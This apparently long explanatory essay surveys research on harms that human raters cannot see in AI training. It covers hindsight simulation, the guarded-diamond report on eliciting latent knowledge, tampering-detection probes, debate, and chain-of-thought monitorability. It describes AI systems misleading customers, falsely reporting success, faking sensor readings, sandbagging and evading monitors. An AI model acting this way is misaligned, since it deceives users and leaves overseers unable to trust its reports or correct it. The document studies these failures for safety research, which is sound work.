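Both chatbots received almost the same first ratings. A company comparing them on ratings given at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to avoid the one that misled people. Similarly, OpenAI saw good ratings for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

People tested these chatbots, but their feedback was not used to train the chatbots. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, with prepared replies and no real purchases. To check the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using simulated customers for simple shopping decisions, though not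 necessarily for decisions with less obvious consequences.

### How good the simulator must be

Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people come to harm so that they can report it would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what happens next. They argue that its mistakes are less dangerous than a rater's because the simulation can be run without the chatbot's advice. Exaggerating a product's merits can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't change the simulated outcome of buying that product, so the chatbot gains nothing by it.

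The main experiments used a simulator with 70 billion parameters. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the 7-billion-parameter model on which the chatbot was based, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Hindsight therefore helped even with a less accurate simulator. But the simulator's task, working out whether a product had a certain feature, was easy. A simulator that never predicted a certain harm would also be unaffected by the chatbot's persuasion, but its users would learn nothing about that harm.

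Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead brings a rater's judgements closer to those of someone who sees every later consequence. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the comparison between two returns is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the rater can tell the reward of each step from what they observe of it. It therefore covers harms that appear late, but not harms that never appear.

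### Harms that hindsight never reveals

Partial hindsight can still leave a chatbot's false claim hidden. One chatbot trained with it told a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned afterwards that its racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper model also had them. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, when it could have been 1. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that nothing was suitable.

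Hindsight is more promising in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot encouraged people to use drugs, because the damage would show in the user's own life. But the follow-up would have to last long enough. One psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues worried about reassurance that delays treatment for years, and a rating collected after a month would miss most of that delay.

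Other harms could stay hidden however long the rating is delayed. In a later comment on his post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave his name on a plaque and attach it to a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. He would care a lot whether his name was really on it. But if someone removed the plaque just before the launch, he might never find out, and he would keep rating the service highly. A rater might also never find out about a killing that leaves no witnesses or records.

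A simulation could in principle show what real hindsight cannot, because it can follow the spacecraft out of the solar system and show that the plaque is missing. A customer who saw this would rate the service badly. But the simulation would have to model whether the plaque is on board, and the program would have to include that detail in what it shows the customer. A program that had not yet learned that customers care about the plaque might simulate the launch in great detail and show them a perfect flight.

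## Asking the AI what the rater cannot see

After watching a perfect simulated flight, a customer could still ask the program whether the plaque was on board. If the program had kept track of the plaque, it would contain the answer, even though nothing on the screen showed it. Similarly, an AI that plans to keep a killing out of the news presumably has some record of the killing, so the rater could ask about it before judging the pictures. However, it is difficult to train an AI to answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer.

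### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person can work out how to operate it, so an AI does. The AI contains a predictor, a model trained to predict what a camera will show next, given its footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video the second model would score highly.

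The search may find a plan that keeps the diamond safe, one in which a thief leaves a convincing fake, or one in which the camera stops showing the real room. All three videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so the rater gives them the same score. But the predictor could hardly forecast the two misleading videos without somehow representing the fake or the tampering. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title.

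Extra cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu favour them. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every one, and because people would then need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

They propose adding a reporter, a component that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. A rater who asked whether the diamond was still in the room and got a truthful "no" could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

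The obvious way to train the reporter is to start with easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault using plans that people can follow, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. People answer questions about these cases, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The hope is that the reporter will then answer truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

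### Two reporters with the same answers

Training of this kind could produce either of two reporters, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the direct translator and the human simulator. When asked "Is the diamond still in the room?", the direct translator answers honestly, using the predictor's calculations to find out what happened to the diamond. The human simulator uses the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

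| Case | Used in training | Honest reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, the honest reporter and the imitating reporter give the same answers, so any reward based on those answers will be the same for both. If people make mistakes, training will favour the imitating reporter. For example, if people answer 10,000 questions and the camera footage misleads them in 20, the honest reporter will disagree with 20 of the labels and the imitating reporter with none. The imitating reporter is the equivalent, for answering questions, of the reward that fits everything the rater sees.

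With an imitating reporter, the AI has as much reason as before to fake the camera's picture. The rater may even be worse off, because they now have a reassuring answer as well as a reassuring picture.

Training might still produce the honest reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and the reporter may only need to put it into words. But they reject a proposed training method if they can conceive of a single case in which it would go wrong, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice. They use this strict standard because they worry that methods that work on today's AI could stop working soon after AI outsmarts people, leaving little time to find new ones.

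### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy is to get answers from someone who knows more than the observer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer looks for signs of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds none and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, so training favours the honest reporter. In the killing example, the operator would be someone who took part in a cover-up and later confessed.

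The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It answers every training question correctly but relies only on what people understand. A very capable AI might exploit a weakness that depends on physics nobody has discovered. The reporter would then answer that the diamond was safe, and no operator could have produced a training case to correct it. Confessions have the same limit, since they reveal only the methods of concealment that people have thought of.

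Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider a remedy that leaves the labels unchanged and penalises the reporter for all the computation its answer depends on, including the predictor's. The imitating reporter needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. In an invented example, the predictor finishes computing what happens to the diamond at step 60 and the video at step 100, and each reporter adds 5 steps of its own. The penalty then covers 65 steps for the honest reporter and 105 for the imitating one.

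But what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the facts are. A thief might first make the camera show an untouched diamond, then take the real one only if nobody can find out. At step 30, the predictor may not yet have computed whether there will be a theft, but it has already computed that the rater will believe there was none. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so can answer "yes" using 35 units of computation. If shortcuts like this ever save computation on the training cases, the penalty for computation will favour a dishonest reporter.

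The report describes several more penalties and a counterexample to each. It is still fairly optimistic, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers at Redwood Research built four collections of texts for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), each with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the collection based on the vault example, every text is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that at first contains a diamond. Three checks then test how hard the hardest object in the vault is, how shiny the shiniest one is, and whether a description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". When all three checks pass, the example is a real positive if the diamond is still there and a fake positive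 if it is gone.

The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, which were simple enough that the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives and the rest failed at least one check. The data did not mark which positives were fake.

Roger and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict the results of the checks. To look for signs of tampering, they then fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers the model computes internally.

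One probe made use of failed tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond and the shine check does not, something has probably interfered with one of them. About 3,000 of the untrusted programs had mixed results like this. Roger and colleagues trained the probe to tell these from trusted programs, then used it on programs that had passed every check. Given a random real positive and a random fake one, it scored the real one as more trustworthy 93% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A second probe, trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones on the hunch that fakes would look stranger than real positives, reached 91%. The researchers are inconsistent about how good these results are. They write in their results section that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their discussion that the best methods almost match it.

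Someone also has to decide how suspicious a program must look before they reject it. The researchers aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and chose the threshold without knowing which programs were fake. With the better probe, 3.8% got through. The threshold also rejects some real positives. It would reject about 38% of them if the scores of real and fake positives followed two bell curves of equal width. Roger and colleagues point out that such false alarms may be tolerable in training, because they only withhold reward from some good work, whereas missing a fake rewards tampering.

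The methods did less well on two other collections. One contains stories about an AI ordered to make a profit, which sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. The probe based on failed tampering again did best but was far from perfect. The other contains computer functions and the tests they have to pass. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method beat the simplest alternatives on this collection. Roger and colleagues are unsure whether the problem is the methods or the collection, which has no failed attempts at tampering to learn from.

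A version of the imitating reporter also appeared in one variant of the stories, where the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe stopped working on this variant, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether there was any tampering. It worked much better to train the entire model to predict such evidence without first training it to predict the measurements, and some versions scored between 90% and 95%.

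The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so these probes were not tested against an AI trying to get past them. An agent in training might learn to tamper in ways that the probes miss. The approach also covers only concrete outcomes that appear quickly and that people could measure if nobody interfered. These might include a hidden killing, but not the harm from reassurance that delays a patient's treatment for years.

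### A few good answers or many poor ones

People can sometimes pay to find out the truth about a hard case. For the same money, an inspector could spend months in one country or a hundred raters could glance at photographs of a hundred countries. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice by training a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions. They priced correct labels at $1 each and labels from a much smaller, less accurate model at $0.10. They trained the larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture for each budget.

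| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few correct labels to train the model on the task, so it is better spent on cheap ones. As the budget grows, additional cheap labels improve the model less, and correct labels become the better purchase. Putting two sample questions with answers in the prompt helped at most budgets and raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65. Whether those answers were correct made little difference, which suggests that the samples mainly helped the model recognise the task.

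More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter model, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten labels, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training methods may have made this test especially easy for it.

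These results are encouraging for the proposal to ask the AI, because a few reliable answers may be enough to train a model to report information it already has. But the researchers had an answer key for every question. When a harm is well hidden, there may be nobody who can supply a correct label. Cheap labels may also be less useful than they were here, because raters who see only calm pictures will all make the same mistake about a hidden killing, and a strong model can easily learn to predict that mistake.

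### Finding knowledge that a model withholds

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to give false answers or withhold information, and then tried to recover the correct answers or the withheld information from them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that closely resembles the contest between the two reporters. The model answered truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others, and the researchers fitted probes only in the truthful contexts. In those contexts, the correct answer always matched the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to track either.

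When the researchers moved the probes to contexts where the model answered falsely, probes that read the middle stages of its computation usually gave the correct answer, while those that read later stages sometimes gave the model's false answer. The model therefore still held the correct information when it answered falsely, and some probes found it although their training did not require them to. But even the middle-stage probes were not always right, and someone without the correct answers could not have known which probes to trust.

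Probes can also fail on kinds of cases they weren't trained on. In a 2025 experiment that *The Truth Was Never Gone* also describes, researchers trained probes on models instructed to deceive, then tried them on models that had learned to deceive without instructions. The probes worked on one of these models but not on another, whose written reasoning and final answer diverged. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often fail on a very different one, and that probes trained separately on different tasks have little in common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, finds that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. Both findings may hold if success depends on how different the tasks are. If so, hidden harms look hard to detect, because the probe has to be trained on cases that people understand and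 then used on cases that they don't.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that some of the good results may come from convenient test data. In the usual tests, no feature of a statement stands out more than its truth, true and false statements are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers removed each of these conveniences in new datasets and tested a range of methods, some of which learn from easy questions and some without labels. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Hidden harms could easily present all three challenges, because what a person would believe may stand out more than the truth, serious harms are rare, and the AI may have no clear answer to some questions about them.

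Another approach is to have a weaker AI investigate a stronger one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a small model acted as an auditor and tried to guess a secret that researchers had trained a more capable model to keep. The auditor guessed right significantly more often when it received information about the other model's internal workings as well as its replies. The same kind of information from the model before it learned the secret didn't help, so the useful clues came from the secret and not from the auditor's general knowledge. This is promising because people will probably have to rely on weaker models to check the most capable ones. But the auditor knew there was a secret to look for, and the researchers could tell it whether its guess was right, whereas a rater looking at calm pictures may not suspect anything.

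### A second AI that objects

The rater could ask a second AI to find faults in the plan, instead of questioning the AI that made it. A critic that sees only the rater's pictures can still point out evidence the rater overlooked, such as freshly dug earth in the corner of a photograph. To find a killing that no picture shows, it needs access to something else, such as an archive of satellite images, or the planner's full records or internal calculations.

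How much such a critic helps depends on whether the rater can check its objections. Suppose a critic has the error rates of the better tampering probe, which missed about 4% of the fakes and, on the bell-curve estimate, would raise a false alarm in about 38% of the real cases. Out of 1,000 calm pictures, 50 hide a killing. The critic objects to 48 of those, but also to 361 of the 950 peaceful ones. Only 12% of its objections are right, so a rater who cannot check them will score a picture at about −1.7 if the critic objects and 9.7 if it doesn't.

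Suppose the critic can show the rater a satellite image of the place it flags, and the image establishes whether a killing occurred. The rater scores the 48 confirmed killings at −90 and dismisses the false alarms. The last column shows what an agent chooses when it faces a reported killing and can either stop the killing at a penalty of 20 or suppress the news at a penalty of 1.

| | Learned value of peace | Learned value of hidden killing | Agent's choice |
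|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 5 | 5 | Suppress the news |
| Objections taken on trust | 5.3 | −1.3 | Suppress the news |
| Objections the rater can check | 9.8 | −86 | Stop the killing |

The true gap between peace and hidden killing is 100. The critic raises the learned gap from 0 to 6.6 if the rater has to trust it, and to about 96 if the rater can check its claims. Only the larger gap changes what the agent does. Rewarding the critic for changing the rater's mind also eases the selection problem, because it gives the critic a reason to search for the graves.

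These figures assume that the critic misses killings at random. If an agent could tell which killings the critic would miss, it could hide one of those for a total of 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, well above the −10.2 it would get for stopping the killing. The booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues adapted to a filter similarly, by switching to a kind of harm the filter was less likely to catch.

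A critic rewarded for persuading the rater could also make up an objection. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose claims the other makes up. Mallen and Belrose mention 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which judges deliberately put at a disadvantage made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. In Wen's experiment on passages, by contrast, a single model argued for its own answer, and training made it more persuasive and the evaluators less accurate. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that persuasive skill is less dangerous when someone argues the other side. The debate experiments also used questions with correct answers that the debaters could find and explain to the judge.

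Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubt that this will always be possible. They assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, and that AI assistants honestly teach people everything they can within the available time and computing power. A predictor may still use information that people haven't been taught, because training can produce accurate predictions without explanations. They give the example of a future model that predicts how proteins fold. Training a model to explain the folding as well might take far more computation. If a theft depended on knowledge that took too much computation to explain, the debaters would not mention it, and a reporter that imitated the best-informed judge would say that the diamond was safe. This objection concerns AI that uses much more information than people can learn from it. It applies less to present systems,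 and many hidden harms, including a mass grave, are easy to understand once someone points them out.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If an agent writes that it will keep a killing out of the news, a person or another AI that reads the reasoning can stop the agent without a probe or a debate. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and its monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper arguing that reading the chain of thought is a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

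OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

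OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. The ability to hide something on request does not show that the model would do so unprompted, and OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the decline also appears outside such tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that the system card, OpenAI's longer safety report on the model, also covers conditions in which the company did nothing to influence what the monitors could see. The card also reports a decrease in standard evaluations, which The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI as calling "substantial".

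When a model is harder to monitor, its other safety results are also harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. As a hypothetical example, if they caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The real difference in detection rates is probably smaller, because OpenAI monitors what an agent does as well as what it writes.

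With the same invented rates, we can calculate how likely a hidden harm is when the reasoning looks innocent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a hidden harm, and that the reasoning never suggests a harm that isn't there. If the reasoning reveals 80% of harms, finding no sign of harm in it reduces the chance to about 1%. If it reveals only 40%, the chance is still about 3%. An admission is strong evidence of harm in both cases, so the reasoning is still worth reading, but the absence of an admission is weaker evidence of safety when monitorability is lower. Using the reasoning to decide an agent's reward would probably make it less reliable still, since the agent could learn to make its reasoning look better, as it could with the rater's other observations.

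Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might extend until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to examine AI systems beyond reading their reasoning.

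Even a complete and candid record can leave out a harm, because an AI has no reason to write about facts that don't affect its task. The AI in Wentworth's story could have truthfully explained every choice of snapshot without mentioning the genocide.

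## Whether prior knowledge can fill the gap

If a friend is upset by news of a massacre, we assume they would also object to one that never made the news, because we already know a lot about what people care about. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing may have learned much of this too. It might therefore infer from the low scores for reported killings that killing is bad even when nobody reports it.

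### From reported killings to hidden ones

In the three-world example, let P be the value of peace and D the change in value due to the deaths. Let E be any further change because the rater sees evidence of them, on the news or elsewhere. A killing that the rater sees is then worth P + D + E. The rater believes that 5% of calm pictures hide a killing, so they score calm pictures at P + 0.05 × D. Comparisons reveal only the gap between these two scores, which is −95, so

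0.95 × D + E = −95

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation.

| What the person minds | D | E | Hidden killing compared with peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths | −100 | 0 | 100 worse |
| The deaths and the evidence | −50 | −47.5 | 50 worse |
| Only the evidence | 0 | −95 | No worse |

All three rows fit the comparisons equally well, with or without satellite images. The comparisons are therefore consistent with killing being bad but do not establish it. The learner also has to assume something about E, for instance that people dislike news of a killing only because of the killing. That makes E zero and D −100. The assumption need not be exact, since D is still about −89 if the evidence itself is worth −10.

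A learner could assign this assumption a probability. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 84% to the hypothesis that only the deaths matter and 16% to the hypothesis that only the evidence matters. Comparisons that both hypotheses predict equally well will not change these probabilities, however many the learner sees.

The rater's mistakes do change the odds. If the rater mistakes the graves in a cloudy satellite image for ploughed fields and the learner does not allow for this, the hypothesis that only the deaths matter predicts an even split between that image and news pictures of mass graves. The hypothesis that only the evidence matters predicts, with β at 0.05, that the rater will choose the cloudy image 99% of the time. Each such choice roughly doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, so three are enough to make it the more probable one. Eleven would be enough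 even if the learner had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. A few such choices can therefore outweigh prior knowledge about values unless the learner has a good account of what the rater believed. The learner might try to draw that account from a pretrained model too.

A bias towards simple rules could also help. *Value systematization* discusses grokking, in which a neural network suddenly generalises well long after its performance on the training data has stopped improving. The standard explanation is that deep learning is biased towards simple solutions that generalise. The post suggests that values could develop in a similar way. "Killing is bad" is simpler than "killing is bad if somebody reports it", so this bias would favour the rule that people want.

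But "do whatever the rater will approve of" is also a short rule for a system that already has a detailed model of what people approve of. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes. A learner could explain someone's behaviour just as simply by assuming they want the opposite of what they really want and always choose badly.

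The discussion in *implications of automated ontology identification* raises the related question of how anyone could guarantee that a method would safely extend people's concepts from easy cases to hard ones without already knowing what people value. One participant doubts that this problem is unavoidable, since a method might answer all the easy questions and only a few of the hard ones, without being able to extend itself indefinitely. For killings, this could mean moving from massacres on the front page to those mentioned once in a local newspaper. There would still be no way to check the method's answers about killings that no one ever reports.

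### What a person's concepts refer to

Even a learner that has settled on "killing is bad" must decide what counts as a killing in its own model of the world. This is part of the question Wentworth raises in *The Pointers Problem*: which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what does it mean for them to correspond?

People sometimes value things that don't exist. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI can't find the thing whose happiness it should promote. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because an AI that uses the person's model of the world may make bad predictions, but the person's values may not be defined in a better model.

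Wentworth thinks other concepts have better prospects. Trees share a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree tells us something about others. Even an alien with a radically different worldview could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions. Killing seems more like a tree than a ghost in this respect, because a death has many predictable effects on bodies, families and population counts. The sincerity of a chatbot's support, which was at issue in the GPT-4o update, is harder to classify.

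The same problem can arise when a single agent's beliefs change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it will no longer be clear which states meet the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a model of what the world contains.

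A precise definition does not prevent such a crisis. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an imaginary machine meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would need a way to identify carbon atoms in whatever model of physics it ended up with.

One way to preserve a goal when an agent's model changes is to define it in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same. AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might manipulate it. Images that showed nothing wrong would satisfy a goal of this kind, even if harm were occurring out of view.

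De Blanc instead tries to translate the old goal into the new model. The method assigns each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. It ignores the states' names and looks for the probabilities that let either model simulate the other as closely as possible, both in what each action leads to and in what the agent observes.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, but then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best match from ten runs of the search translates the right end of the old corridor into the right end of the new one, so the agent keeps its goal. The match also divides the middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, it would now value that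 position at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5. The structure of the corridor does not determine whether the agent's goal should give the middle position any value at all.

The same method could easily mistranslate a hidden harm. Suppose a person's model contains only peace and reported killing, because it has never occurred to them that a killing might go unreported. The AI's model adds hidden killing, which produces calm pictures, as peace does, rather than the pictures of mass graves expected from reported killing. The method would therefore tend to treat hidden killing as a kind of peace and give it a value of 10, although the person would be horrified to learn of the deaths. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

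### Using the person's beliefs or the AI's

Abram Demski replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a translation between mismatched models from outside, because people have preferences about how to handle the mismatch. He proposes that an AI should adopt a person's way of forming beliefs along with their values. If an AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and the person didn't, it could make plans that the person would have no reason to trust, even if it understood their values perfectly. If the person had good reason to trust the AI's beliefs, an AI that reasoned as they did would trust them too, so nothing would be lost.

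Demski means that the AI should copy the way of forming beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than their actual beliefs, which are often badly mistaken. In the killing example, most people would agree that they should change their minds if they saw good evidence. Suppose the AI has records that are 50 times as likely to exist if there is a hidden killing as if there is peace. Someone who started from the rater's 5% and took the records into account would put the chance of a killing at 72% and value the situation at about −62, although the pictures alone score 5. This gives the AI a reason to act on evidence the rater has not seen. But the calculation uses −90 as the value of a hidden killing, so the AI must already have learned that unseen deaths matter.

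Demski imagines a person who wants to get rid of depression but cannot follow the details of how it works. This person might reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed more than their own. They could trust an AI in the same way if they had grounds to believe that its estimates followed the truth. Demski insists on judging the AI's estimates against the truth rather than against the person's own, since an AI could make the two agree by deceiving the person.

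He also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which people base honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives on the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned there were no ghosts, they might no longer know what was right, and they would not trust their first reaction. An AI that predicted this reaction and acted on it would not give them what they wanted, because they would first want time and help to think.

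In her review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy observes that people learn, so their present model of the world is best seen as a starting point. In her mathematical model, a person has a broad outline of the world that includes the things they care about but leaves open much of how those things work. More detailed hypotheses fill in the outline, and each has a rule for translating its states back into the outline. If the outline distinguishes living people from dead ones, for example, a hypothesis about cells has to specify which arrangements of cells count as a living person. Rewards apply to the outline, so the person can replace one detailed hypothesis with another without losing track of what they value. But the outline itself never changes, which could be a problem for someone whose outline includes ghosts.

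Kosoy agrees that the AI should use the person's starting beliefs, but asks how an AI with those beliefs could do better than a person who already acts almost as well as they allow. She answers that the AI can observe and do different things. For example, it might have access to satellite images, and it can use a programmable computer to consider more hypotheses than a person could.

Prior knowledge helps when the harm appears somewhere in what the AI observes. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure to learn when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Her article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents whose rewards depend on things they cannot observe. It finds that such problems may not be learnable without certain assumptions about the reward.

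Christiano had doubts about a more basic step several years before his report on the guarded diamond. What he called the "easy goal inference problem" is to work out what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what they would do in every situation. Despite the name, he thought this was still hard. A learner could assume that whatever people do is what they want, which would fit their behaviour perfectly but treat every mistake as a preference. To do better, it needs an account of how people make mistakes, and many different accounts fit the same behaviour.

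He made the point in response to a proposal that considered three ways an AI could plan after inferring a person's values and model of the world. We can apply all three to the hidden killing and to the peace mission, which the rater rejected because they thought there was only a 5% chance of a killing.

- The AI could imitate the person, who would not send the mission.
- It could search for the plan that looks best according to the person's model. It would still leave the mission out, since it would use the person's 5%.
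- It could translate the person's values into its own model and use its own predictions. It would then send the mission, provided that the translation was correct.

The proposal treated the translation as a separate problem. Christiano replied that any solution to goal inference would probably also deal with translation, but that solving translation would not help much with goal inference. He suspected that even the easy version of goal inference had no well-defined answer, and preferred approaches that did not depend on solving it. He also thought researchers should first find out when human judgements carry over to unfamiliar situations at all, and he was pessimistic about this. Whether judgements of reported killings carry over to hidden ones is the same question.

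### Understanding what people mean

Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought the problem might largely solve itself. An advanced AI would probably understand well what people mean by their words, including what they would want those words to mean if they were wiser and more consistent. It would therefore already have the concepts it needed, and the only remaining problem would be getting it to care about what they describe. The commenter imagined talking to an alien about happiness until both understood it the same way. The alien might still not care whether people were happy, but that would be quite a different problem from a child's belief in ghosts.

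Wentworth answered with an example. Suppose developers train an AI to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants, but a design will still meet the AI's goal if the person doesn't notice its side effects until after pressing the button. Wentworth argued that for the AI to do what people mean, the training signal has to refer to what they mean.

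The two largely agree about the AI in this example but differ over whether the training signal is part of the pointers problem. For hidden harms, the signal is the more pressing part. Williams and colleagues studied a booking assistant that received its tool's error message and still learned to tell users that it had succeeded.

Later commenters could point to working language models. One remarked that we can now ask an AI to pass the butter, and it will pass the butter on the table, though no one has given it a mathematical definition of butter. This is a good reason to worry less about everyday concepts, but the person who asks for butter can see whether they have received it. A request for "a peaceful country" is harder to check, and an AI could satisfy the person who made it by showing them calm pictures.

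### Whether moral concepts carry over

For an AI to apply "killing is bad" to cases unlike those people have judged, its concepts must resemble human ones in the relevant ways. Wentworth and a colleague have been developing a theory of natural latents to explain when different minds will form the same concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises their work for mostly using examples like dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely concepts like friendship or goodness, which much of the discussion about AI and values depends on.

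The author proposes trying out the mathematics on a list of examples, ranging from balls, oranges and a dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness. This is a plan for checking a theory and does not test any AI. The list covers only nouns and leaves relationships such as cause and effect for later, so it does not yet cover judgements like "the agent caused these deaths".

In the comments, one reader asks whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligent AI. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but we would hardly call that person dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. An AI might come to see people in the same way. Its concept of honesty could then match ours in every conversation between equals but not apply to its dealings with us.

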